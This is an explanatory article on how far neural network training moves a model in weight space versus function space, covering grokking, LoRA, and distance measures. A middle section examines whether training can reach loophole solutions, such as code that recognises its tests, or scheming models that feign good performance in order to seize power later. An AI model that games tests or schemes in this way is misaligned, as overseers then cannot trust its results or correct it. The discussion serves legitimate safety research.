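# Weight distance and functional distance: how far neural network training travels

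## Weights, functions and late changes in training

Weight distance and functional distance measure how much training has changed a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The small networks used in laboratory studies of training often have a few hundred thousand weights, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Weight distance compares the weights before and after training, and functional distance compares the network's outputs for the same inputs. One distance can be large while the other is small.

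### How training moves a network

We can write all the weights as one long list, θ, and treat it as the coordinates of a point. Two weights would place the point on a sheet of paper, and although nobody can picture the space for 175 billion weights, length and direction still make sense there. The network with weights θ computes a function f_θ. For an input x it outputs f_θ(x), which in a language model is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next word or word fragment.

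Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers on a set of examples. For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The loss is zero if the network gives every correct answer a probability of 1, and ln 97, or about 4.6, if it spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers.

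Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Calculus gives the gradient g(θ), the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η g(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. In practice programmers usually compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples and use refinements such as the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each weight separately. Training is still a path of thousands or millions of short steps through weight space. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

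Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, logged the weights of a small network every 200 steps, which gave about 101 snapshots of a single run. Checkpoints let researchers measure how far the weights had moved by a given step and test what the network could do at that point.

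A large network can fit its training examples by storing the answers, so a low training loss alone doesn't show that it has learned the rule behind the data. To check, researchers test the network on held-out examples, which are kept out of training.

### Two locations for one network

Each checkpoint is a point in weight space, and its weights determine the function the network computes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Different weights can produce the same function. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another computes the same function with weights (2, 3) as with (1, 6), because both multiply the input by six.

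Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, followed real networks in both spaces at once. They trained one image-recognition design from three random starting points on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After every epoch they saved the weights, and also the network's outputs on one fixed batch of validation images. The three runs began far apart in weight space and drifted further apart as training went on. In function space they started at nearly the same point, since networks with random weights give much the same outputs on average, and they kept to nearly the same path through early training before they separated. All three ended up fitting the training pictures perfectly and scoring about 50% on new ones. Someone with only the weights to look at would have concluded that the runs had little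 in common. (The plots squeeze very high-dimensional distances into two dimensions, so they are good for the general shape and not for detail.)

The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples, so two sets of weights can have the same training loss but behave very differently on other inputs. An unusual experiment from OpenAI showed this clearly.

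### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrapped around like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, counting runs from 0 to 96 and starts again, so 60 + 50 = 13. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random share of the table and held out the rest. They represented every number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 14 is next to 15, so the network could learn any structure only from the equations. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that encode the symbols.

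In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Held-out loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell. They called this late generalisation "grokking", after a word for deep understanding from a Robert Heinlein novel.

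That curve is an extreme case. The team extended the run to a million steps, ten times its usual budget, to show how late generalisation can begin. Grokking typically occurred when the training share was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed when the training share was around 25–30%. One polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, never generalised within the budget, even when the network trained on 95% of the table.

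Such a run goes from a memorising solution to a generalising one. A memorising solution is a set of weights that fits the training examples but does about as well as guessing on held-out ones, which is roughly 1% correct modulo 97. A generalising solution fits both. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) describes the weights with minimal training loss as a large set and the generalising weights as a subset of it. Training loss can steer a network into the large set, but it barely distinguishes between the members of that set.

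For modular addition, researchers know in some detail what a generalising solution looks like. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. It fitted those pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. They then took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotating around a circle:

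1. For inputs a and b, the network computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Each input becomes an angle.
2. Using the school identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, it combines these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which puts the sum on the circle.
3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its maximum, exactly when c is the correct answer.

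A single value of k would be unreliable because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The main network added the results for five values of k, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. This is strong evidence that the network had stopped depending on stored answers, at least for a network this small on a task with one simple rule.

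Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, is one candidate for what pushes a network from one kind of solution to the other when both have almost no training loss. Its simplest form adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the pull. The AdamW optimiser, which both teams used for most of their runs, shrinks the weights directly instead. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, every step shrinks each weight by a thousandth before the gradient update. Among weights that fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours those closer to zero.

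In Power and colleagues' tests, weight decay more than halved the data that a network needed, compared with most other interventions. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values also helped, though less. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any device that discourages overfitting), but the famous division run grokked with no weight decay. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in task, architecture and batch size. Bertolotti and Cazzola list further experiments in which networks grokked even when a penalty pushed the weights outward. Weight decay looks like a common cause of grokking, but probably not the only one.

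*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and also made it disappear on algorithmic tasks. This required deliberately chosen conditions, so the result is no reason to expect a sudden late change in every large training run.

### Fine-tuning

The networks in these experiments start from random weights. In most practical work, a developer takes a network that has already gone through a long initial run, called pretraining, and trains it further on new data or a new objective, which is called fine-tuning. An increasing share of improvements in AI capability comes from this later stage, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In fine-tuning, distance is measured from the pretrained network, which can already do a great deal.

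In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the desired output, which for a chat model are pairs of instructions and good responses. Training raises the probability of each given response, word by word, with the same kind of loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge samples from the model and their judgements train a second network, the reward model, to do the scoring. Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first, since the model has to produce some decent responses before judgements can improve it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the stages in the same order: instruction tuning, reward model, reinforcement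 learning.

The training objective affects which function the network learns. Supervised examples specify the desired behaviour on particular inputs, while a reward measures only how good a response was, so very different functions may receive the same reward.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which many developers now use. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns only a change to it, in a restricted form:

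W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number. For r = 1, the change is one column multiplied by one row, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. For larger r, the change is a sum of r such pieces. In the largest GPT-3 model, where d and k can both be 12,288, a full matrix has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have 98,304 at rank 4. Hu and colleagues could store an adapted version of GPT-3 in 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. B starts at zero, so the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one.

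The rank of BA limits the form of the weight change but not its size, since even a rank-1 matrix can have arbitrarily large entries. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ to get an ordinary weight matrix and measure its distance from W₀ as usual.

The restriction reduces performance surprisingly little. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues report an average of 87.2 for the model RoBERTa base with 0.3 million trainable weights, against 86.4 with all 125 million trained. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and finds similar performance across most post-training settings. The company sells a LoRA-based training service, so its finding warrants some caution, but it agrees with Hu and colleagues' result. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods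 nevertheless leave weight matrices with very different internal structure.

So a run can end far from its starting point in weights but close to it in function, or the reverse, which complicates the claim that training finds only nearby solutions. When training appears to have travelled far, or hardly at all, which distance is meant, and does the answer matter for what training can find?

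## What "nearby" means in the claim that training finds only nearby solutions

The meaning of "nearby" matters most for unintended solutions. Suppose a company trains a language model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. Correct programs earn the reward, but so do programs that recognise the tests and print the expected answers. A model that learns to write test-recognising programs has found a loophole solution, which scores well on the training objective in a way its designers did not intend.

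*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) asks when optimising a proxy, a stand-in for what the designers want, could make behaviour worse. In the paper, optimising means running a search such as gradient descent, whether or not it reaches an optimum. A loophole therefore does no harm if training never reaches it. If training finds only nearby solutions and the loopholes are far away, designers have less reason to worry about them.

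People use "nearby" to mean that a solution is close to the starting point in its weights, in the work gradient descent must do to reach it, or in the model's behaviour. Some evidence also supports the view that distance from the start hardly matters.

### Nearby in weights

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that training a large network searches very close to its starting weights. He was revising Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. Wentworth replaced the subnetworks with a linear approximation. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes both ideas.

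Write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and θ₀ for the starting weights. For a small change Δ in the weights,

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∇f(x, θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. This is the many-dimensional version of replacing a curve with its tangent line at one point. Each choice of Δ turns the right-hand side into a particular function of x, and together these functions make up the tangent space at θ₀. They are Wentworth's lottery tickets.

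His case rests on research showing that the weights of large networks change very little during training on practical problems. If so, the approximation stays accurate throughout training, and fitting the training data amounts to solving linear equations for the entries of Δ. A large network usually has far more weights than training examples, so the equations have many solutions, and in Wentworth's account gradient descent picks one more or less at random. He described training as "a selection process rather than a construction process". Researchers call the regime he had in mind lazy training.

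This version of the claim requires the trained weights to be close enough to θ₀ that the linear approximation there still predicts what the trained network does. One way to test this is to solve the linear problem directly and check whether the result matches that of ordinary training.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches.) They trained a small network a million times, from different random weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They also drew ten million samples from the neural tangent kernel, an idealisation of linearised training for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images.

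The average error was similar, at 1.69% for the linearised version and 1.88% for ordinary training, and ordinary training reached every function the linearised version did. But about a third of the ordinary runs ended at functions that appeared in none of the ten million linearised samples, so on this easy task the tangent space accounted for about two-thirds of what training found. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps caused the difference, but they had not confirmed this.

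Another objection comes from Frankle's own later work. He and his colleagues tested whether copies of a network trained on the same data in different random orders end up in the same connected low-loss region. In small experiments on handwritten digits, they did so even when copied at initialisation. With ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two much larger image-recognition networks, they did so only when copied after a short early stretch of training. That stretch apparently settles something the starting weights leave open, which is a problem for a theory of large networks that relies on an approximation made at initialisation.

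There is also a dispute about what it means for a solution to be available at initialisation. A team at Uber AI took untrained networks and deleted a well-chosen subset of the weights, with no other training. The remaining subnetworks classified handwritten digits far better than guessing, which would get 90% of them wrong. The team suggested that choosing which weights to delete is a form of training. On that view, a subnetwork is available at initialisation only in the sense that some choice of deletions produces it. Wentworth's version doesn't involve deleting weights, but it faces a similar difficulty, since a function in the tangent space is available only in the sense that some Δ produces it, and training still has to find that Δ.

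Even if Wentworth is right, his picture does little to rule out loopholes, because the tangent space contains everything the linear approximation can express, including unwanted solutions. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that deceptive circuits are present before training begins. In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary, reported in *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks at random among the rest. A deceptive ticket that scores perfectly is then as likely to be picked as any other, and Kokotajlo adds that we should expect deceptive tickets to outnumber aligned ones. That is an assumption, since nobody has counted the tickets. But Wentworth agreed that such problems are harder to deal with if training selects among existing circuits than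 if it builds new ones. Biological evolution took a long time to build anything resembling an agent, whereas a selection process has its candidates from the first step.

### Nearby in work

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "near" in a sense that has little to do with length. The report is about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer would be an extreme kind of loophole solution. Carlsmith assumes that the model understands the training process acting on it, which he calls situational awareness, and that people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as pursuing goals. A model that pursues a max-reward goal on the training data earns about as much reward as its abilities allow. An episode is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards the model for results.

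His "nearest max-reward goal" argument runs as follows:

1. By the time the model understands its training, it is probably pursuing a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
2. It already knows enough about the world to do well in training for ulterior reasons.
3. The easiest way for gradient descent to give it a max-reward goal is to make it a schemer.
4. So gradient descent makes it a schemer.

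Most of the dispute is over step 3 and what "easiest" means. Carlsmith uses "ease" and "nearness" to mean whatever modification gradient descent will make. Mechanically, this is roughly "the direction of the steepest gradient in the reward landscape". He also has a looser picture, in which gradient descent can do only a limited amount of work and does as little of it as possible on the model's goals.

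The main reason to think schemers are easy to make is that many different goals could lead a model to scheme. For example, a model might learn to collect gold coins within each episode. If its goal lost that time limit, so that it aimed for gold coins over all of time, it may have a reason to play along now and seize power later. Other changes to a goal could have the same effect. A model that cares about solving one maths problem correctly, with no deadline, could become a schemer if it came to want many more problems solved, or became less willing to risk a wrong answer.

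Carlsmith compares this to restaurants. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of a house, the closest is probably Chinese, even if any given Mexican restaurant is about as close as any given Chinese one. He notes in a footnote that if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same distant neighbourhood, their number no longer makes it likely that one of them is closest. Schemer-like goals might cluster in this way, because a model with a short-term goal must extend its time horizon to reach any of them. If that extension takes a fixed amount of work, a harmless goal that takes less work to reach is closer than all of them.

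Harmless goals also have a head start. Before the model understands its training, it cannot scheme, and training pushes it towards whatever earns reward directly. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up collecting all round gold things, and narrowing that goal to gold coins looks like a modest correction. Another model might pursue gold but sometimes give it up to satisfy its curiosity, and training could simply remove the curiosity. The advantage grows if a model has no separate component that stores its goal. Carlsmith thinks a model's apparent goals may come from a tangle of habits and impulses, all formed by rewards within the episode. Redirecting the whole tangle towards long-term power would then take much more work than adjusting it slightly.

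Carlsmith calls the incrementalism objection relatively strong. Gradient descent follows the local slope and cannot jump to a better solution, so each tiny change to the weights has to increase reward immediately. If training extends the coin-collector's horizon by a minute, it isn't clear that the model gains any reason to scheme, and without one the change brings no extra reward. Carlsmith compares the model to a person who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to that person's synapses seems likely to make him devote his life to the distant future.

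Against this, Carlsmith points out that intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable in spaces with so many dimensions, and that people once had similar intuitions about the evolution of eyes. There is also a route that avoids the problem. If one of a model's many drives already leads to a little scheming, training can strengthen it gradually. He concludes that the argument fails if scheming offers no gradient to follow, that nobody can count on this, and that he is left with "some substantive additional worry". All of this is argument by analogy and intuition, with no experiment behind it. (His overall estimate of about 25% for scheming covers every route to it, in advanced goal-directed models trained by baseline methods.)

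The amount of work training needs to reach a solution differs from both weight distance and functional distance. Suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, currently at 0. A solution at −0.2 has maximum reward, but the reward dips on the way there. In the other direction, the reward climbs steadily to an equally good solution at 50. Gradient descent with small steps ends up at 50, although the solution at −0.2 is 250 times closer. Distance is also the same in both directions, but if the reward rises along a path from A to B, gradient descent can't follow that path back to A.

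Functional distance also fails to match this sense of "nearby", but for a different reason. A schemer and an honest model that both earn the maximum reward could give identical outputs on every training input. Their functional distance on those inputs would be zero, yet one might be far harder for training to reach than the other.

Testing such a claim requires many training runs. Researchers could start them all from the same checkpoint, vary the random order of the data, and record which solution each run reaches and whether the reward rose all the way along its path. If runs regularly reached solutions on the far side of a deep dip in reward, the incrementalism objection would be much weaker. Shallow dips would count for less, since the noise from random batches can carry a network across them. Scheming is a poor subject for this experiment because a schemer would pass the tests meant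 to expose it, whereas programs that recognise their tests would be easier to detect.

### Nearby in behaviour

Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model produces. If the coding model never writes a program that recognises its tests, training never rewards it for doing so. This is the most intuitive reason to expect training not to find distant loopholes.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* contains an argument of this type. It describes an AI that has been rewarded for picking up rubbish, which has strengthened its rubbish-related computations. The AI knows that pressing a certain button would trigger the same strengthening process. Turner argues that its present decisions will not aim at obtaining reward, because training has never reinforced thoughts about obtaining it. He treats the conditions under which reward does become the target as a separate question.

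Researcher Quintin Pope made a complementary point on the podcast AXRP in 2023, saying that most of a language model's cognition comes from learning to predict text, with "a little bit of RL on top of that" to direct it in useful ways. He was comparing language models with human brains and made no claim about loopholes. But if reinforcement learning only steers existing abilities, it is natural to expect the resulting model to resemble the original. The proportions may have shifted since 2023, given that the International AI Safety Report 2026 credits the training after pretraining with a growing share of progress. Neither Turner nor Pope argues that training never reaches a distant loophole.

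That general claim depends on functional distance, with the situations that the model meets in training as the reference inputs. More exactly, it depends on how likely the starting model is to stumble on the loophole. If each attempt has probability p of using it, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a behavior has a probability p of one in a million on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in a million attempts is about 63%. If p is one in a trillion, that chance is about one in a million. Even if the behavior appears and is rewarded, a single instance may raise p only slightly.

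The calculation holds p fixed, but p can change during training because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. The coding model might first earn a little extra reward by reading the test files to find its own bugs. It might then handle one awkward test as a special case, and later handle all of them that way. Through small steps like these, a long training run can produce behavior that the original model had almost no chance of showing, provided that each intermediate step earns some reward, which is Carlsmith's condition again.

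Ajeya Cotra gives a more general reply on the blog Cold Takes. She considers whether a powerful model will play the training game, that is, work out how its training scores it and act to score well. She argues that anyone who expects it won't is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent is "consistently suboptimal". She would want to see researchers make many successful guesses of that kind before relying on one.

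Gradient descent produces abilities that the starting network lacked, since no network with random weights can hold a conversation. But supervised training moves the model directly towards the right output, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce that output only after the model produces it. A model's behaviour also affects what it experiences, so a model that always turns left in a maze learns nothing about what lies to the right. Turner's argument therefore applies most strongly to loopholes that earn no reward until complete, and much less to those where partial progress earns reward.

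Researchers could test the claim on a real training run by sampling the starting model a very large number of times, estimating how often it uses the loophole, and comparing that rate with the finished model's. If the rate was negligible at the start and high at the end, that would be evidence against the claim. Comparing successive checkpoints would not settle the question, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

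### Sampling instead of searching

All three ideas assume that the starting point and path of training affect where it ends. Mingard and colleagues' main result suggests that, for networks trained from random weights, this matters less than one would think. They compared how often gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data with how often the same function appears when weights are drawn at random and only the draws that fit are kept.

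For a function f that fits the training set S, the probability under random drawing is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, before any training, and P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S. If one fitting function arises from one random draw in a thousand and another from one in a hundred thousand, random drawing is a hundred times more likely to produce the first. Drawing weights until one set happened to label 10,000 images correctly would take impractically long, so the team estimated these probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely approximates very wide random networks.

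The main experiment used the task of classifying digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images, and distinguished functions by their labels on 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of those test images, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the million gradient-descent runs and 90% of the million simulated random draws. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which covered 97.7% of the gradient-descent runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The two methods' probabilities for the same function usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

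A factor of ten allows for real differences, but it is small compared with a range of probabilities that spans hundreds of orders of magnitude. Accuracy was also similar. Gradient descent averaged 1.88 errors per hundred images and random drawing averaged 1.61, while a labelling picked blindly would get about half of the images wrong. The bias towards accurate functions must therefore come mostly from how the network's design maps weights to functions, and gradient descent adds comparatively little. The pattern held, though less closely in some cases, for other network designs, for clothing pictures and film reviews, and for several optimisers including Adam.

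*Why neural networks generalise* summarises this as a rule that training behaves like a draw from the initialisation distribution, conditioned on the result being optimal. At one point it also states that the trained weights themselves follow this distribution. The experiment did not test that stronger claim, because Mingard and colleagues compared labels on 100 test images and did not examine where in weight space the trained networks lay.

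On this view, training finds a loophole solution if that solution takes up a large share of the weight space that scores well, whether or not it is close to the start. The idea resembles Carlsmith's restaurants, except that the count covers the whole space rather than only the neighbourhood of the current model. A solution that is easy to describe does not necessarily take up a large share. *Why neural networks generalise* gives the example of copying a binary number from input to output. The rule is simple to state, but a standard fully connected network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even ones, because few settings of its weights perform exact copying.

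The sampling view would be in doubt if the choice of optimiser or the starting weights strongly predicted which function a network learned. Mingard and colleagues found small effects of the optimiser and the batch size. One participant in the same discussion suspected that the quirks of gradient descent would show more with longer training. The experiments don't settle this, because the standard runs stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy and the longer ones continued for only 64 more epochs. A network that groks may need thousands of epochs, during which it changes from one function that fits the training data to another. Fine-tuning is even further from what the team tested, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights instead of randomly drawn ones.

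### The missing premise

The argument "the weights hardly changed, so training found no loophole" starts from weight distance and ends with a claim about behaviour. To connect the two, it needs a bound on how far the function can move. Writing D for functional distance and ε for the largest weight change, the bound has the form

D(f_θ, f_θ₀) ≤ M whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε

and the argument also needs every loophole to lie further than M from the starting function. Wentworth's approximation does not supply these premises. A network can stay within the range where its outputs change in proportion to its weights, and the outputs can still change a great deal if the proportion is large.

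The choice of reference inputs also matters, because networks that match on the training set can differ elsewhere, as memorising and generalising solutions do. For this reason, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe. A small M on the training inputs would not rule out a loophole that affects only other inputs, so the bound has to hold on the inputs where the loophole would show.

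## How each distance is measured

To check a bound of that form, researchers need to measure how far the weights moved and how far the function moved. Both distances are easy to compute, but each has several versions, and two versions of the same distance can give opposite impressions of the same training run.

### Distance, path length and angle

The standard weight distance is the length of the straight line between two points in weight space, which researchers also call the L2 distance:

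‖θ − θ₀‖ = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² )

The sum runs over all n weights, so this is Pythagoras's theorem in n dimensions. With many weights, tiny individual changes add up. If each of 7 billion weights changes by 0.0001, up or down, the distance is √(7 × 10⁹) × 0.0001, or about 8.4. Dividing by the weight norm gives that number a scale:

relative distance = ‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, the norm is about √(7 × 10⁹) × 0.02 ≈ 1,670, and the network has moved by 0.5% of its norm. Changing a single weight by 8.4 would give the same absolute and relative distances, although that weight would then be more than 400 times the typical size. Neither measure shows how the change is distributed over the weights.

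Dividing the distance by √n instead gives the root-mean-square change per weight, which is 0.0001 here. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) reports that each weight has to move less in a larger network to reach a given loss, and concludes that larger networks find solutions closer to their starting points. This is true per weight, but the total distance need not shrink, because a network with 100 times as many weights covers the same straight-line distance when each weight moves a tenth as far. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that measured the total, notes that it grew slightly with width in some very wide networks.

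The thesis also trained networks on images with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. The more random labels a network had to fit, the further its weights moved, so memorising random labels took more movement than learning a pattern. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, had argued that ordinary training restricts the distance from initialisation even though nothing in the loss requires it, and that this limits what large networks can learn. They left open why this happens and whether it is enough to explain generalisation.

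The straight line misses detours. Path length adds up the individual steps:

path length = Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖

A training run that ends at its starting weights has a distance of zero, however long its path. If a million steps of equal length point in random directions, the path is about a thousand times as long as the distance, because a random walk of T steps ends only about √T step-lengths from its start. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) applies this idea to single weights, comparing each weight's relative displacement, |w(T) − w(0)| / |w(0)|, with the length of its path. Weights that drifted at random would have long paths and small displacements, but the network studied had no such weights, and the two quantities rose together.

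Measured path length also depends on the number of steps between checkpoints. Xu's checkpoints, taken every 200 steps, can give only a lower bound, because the straight line between two checkpoints leaves out any detours between them.

Two further measures separate the length of the weight vector from its direction:

norm ratio r = ‖θ‖ / ‖θ₀‖

cosine similarity c = (θ · θ₀) / (‖θ‖ ‖θ₀‖)

The norm ratio r and the cosine c together determine the relative distance, whose square is 1 + r² − 2rc. Either one alone can miss a large change, because flipping the sign of every weight leaves r at 1 and doubling every weight leaves c at 1. In the example of 7 billion weights, if the changes are unrelated to the weights' existing values, r is about 1.0000125 and c about 0.9999875. Both round to 1.000, so a reported cosine of 1.000 doesn't show that fine-tuning had no effect.

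All these measures compare weights position by position, so they can also give a large distance between two networks that compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units.

### Counting the weights that changed

Some researchers count changed weights instead of measuring how far they moved. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the unchanged share as

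1 − ‖θ − θ₀‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ is the number of entries that are not zero. In a set of published models, at least 68.5% of the weights were the same before and after reinforcement learning. The count misses the size of the changes, and it depends heavily on how computers store numbers.

Most language models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, which is between two and three decimal digits. The gap between a weight w and the nearest other bf16 numbers is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. For a weight of about 0.02 the gap is 0.00012, so if training moves the weight by 0.00005, rounding puts it back where it was. Suppose all 7 billion weights were about 0.02 in size and each moved by 0.00005. The true distance would be 4.2, but the checkpoints saved in bf16 before and after would be identical.

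Training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps, and round only the copy that computes the outputs. Small updates build up in the master copy until they change the rounded copy. Without the master copy, those updates are lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that an update of 0.00001 cannot change any bf16 weight larger than about 0.004. In the part of the robot-control model SmolVLA that produces actions, 88% of the weights are larger than that.

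*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect of single training steps on five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The learning rate was 0.000003, and a typical update moves a weight by about that amount, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 20 such updates in the same direction before its bf16 value changed.

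Comparing the first and last checkpoints therefore gives a different count from comparing neighbouring steps. The rule for calling two weights equal matters too. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks* ignores differences of up to 0.00001, but neighbouring bf16 numbers below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so some real changes go uncounted. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, scaled the tolerance to the weight instead and counted a weight as unchanged only if

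|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ| ≤ 0.001 × max(|θᵢ|, |θ₀ᵢ|)

A bf16 weight counts as unchanged only if its values before and after training are identical. By this count, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8%. When the team raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the apparent inactivity disappeared.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why most weights appear unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that update size and rounding alone would leave 95–98% of weights unchanged at each step. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain this, because the fp32 master copy preserves small updates, and that reinforcement learning also concentrates its visible changes in particular regions of the weights. Both could be right, since the first claim concerns single steps and the second concerns whole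 runs. Either way, nearly every weight can have moved even when 99% are reported as unchanged, as *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also points out.

### Movement along principal components

A series of checkpoints can also show whether training moved in many directions or only a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points is most spread out. It gives each direction a variance, and with the variances sorted from largest to smallest, the share of movement along the top K is

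(λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

Two or three components can account for most of the movement even when a path has no preferred direction, so a high share does not show that training stayed within a thin slice of weight space. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They calculated the shares for a long random walk in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Component k receives a share of 6/(π²k²), so the first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15%, and the first twelve together for 95%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The early points of a long walk lie far from the late ones, so a single line from early to late captures most of the spread.

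They then trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. The variances looked like those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, which suggests a steady drift in addition to random movement. The useful evidence is therefore how much the components' shares of the variance exceed those of a random walk. These shares also don't measure distance, because a path a hundred times longer with the same shape has the same shares.

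### Measuring the change in outputs

To measure functional distance, researchers choose reference inputs x₁ to x_N, run both networks on them and compare the outputs. The equivalent of the straight-line distance, which Benjamin and colleagues used for their plots, is

D(f, g) = √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² )

The average covers only the reference inputs, so differences between the two networks on other inputs don't affect D. This is true of every measure below.

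When the outputs are probabilities, the most common measure is KL divergence. For one input, with P and Q as the two networks' probabilities for each possible output y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Researchers average the KL divergence over the reference inputs. KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ, so KL is not strictly a distance.

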